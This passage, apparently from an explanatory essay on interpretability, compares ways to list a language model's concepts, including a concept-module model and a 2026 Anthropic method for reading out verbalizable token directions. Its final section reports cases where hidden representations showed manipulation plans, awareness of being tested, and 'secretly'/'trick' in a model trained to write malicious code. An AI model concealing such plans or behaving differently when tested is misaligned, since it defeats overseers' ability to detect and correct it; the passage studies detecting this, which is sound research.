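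Browsing helps people find entries they wouldn't have searched for, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent. A dangerous latent with a harmless description would also appear among harmless ones, where a user would have little reason to inspect it.

### Models with a built-in list

Another option is to build models whose features are easier to list. Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, so that each neuron would represent one feature and the list would have one entry per neuron. In their toy networks, penalizing activity removed superposition but made the networks less accurate. They expected a large loss of performance in language models, which have many rare features to store. A mixture-of-experts model might lose less, because it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

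Madsen and colleagues instead gave a model a list of concepts during training. To make the list, they collected hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts and trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on text labelled this way.

The concepts enter through a module between the main network and the final step that scores possible tokens. The module expresses each score as an exact sum of contributions, so researchers can see how much a concept added to a token's score. They can also strengthen or suppress the concept directly. The module accounts for 4 percent of the model's parameters. On standard tests, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training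 compute.

Anything outside the 33,000 concepts goes into a channel for unknown concepts or into a remainder. The training method encourages the directions for unknown concepts to be perpendicular to those for known ones, so that the two sets hold different information. Without the channel and the remainder, the model would have to make every prediction from the list alone.

This avoids the problem of finding and naming the listed concepts, but it doesn't make the list complete. Each entry stands for thousands of tags on average. Many of those tags may differ only in wording, but a rare and dangerous topic could be merged into a broader entry or end up in the unknown channel. The module also comes after the main network, which has most of the parameters and can still use features that aren't on the list. So the sum shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the model arrived at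 them. Developers also can't use the method to inspect a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studies only the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For every token in the model's vocabulary, its method finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

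To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations h affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts, which gave a matrix J with d rows and d columns. The model's output matrix W turns final activations into a score for each token. Leaving out a normalisation step, the scores for the earlier layer are therefore

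scores = W J h

The highest-scoring tokens describe the activations. For a layer with 10,000 dimensions, J has 100 million entries, compared with 20 trillion parameters for the billion-latent dictionary. The list has one direction per token, so the researchers also know its length in advance.

These directions affect what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was among the highest-scoring tokens just before the answer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

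They also split the representations of concepts into a part made of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's representation put that other concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the remainder was swapped.

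This makes the method promising for safety tests. In some evaluations, the high-scoring tokens included "leverage" and "manipulation" although the model's output mentioned no plans of that kind. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared when the model detected that it was being tested. Suppressing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the high-scoring tokens included "secretly" and "trick".

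The list leaves out most of what the model represents. At most about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in a layer. The basic method also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its results are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the model.

A concept can also affect the model's output without its word appearing among the high-scoring tokens. In one experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the high-scoring tokens while it read the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" was among those tokens at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information in both cases.

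According to Anthropic, the model doesn't use these representations for most of what it does, including producing fluent sentences and recalling simple facts. When the researchers blocked them, Claude still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning. The method therefore seems better at detecting deception that requires planning than at detecting harmful behaviour that has become automatic.
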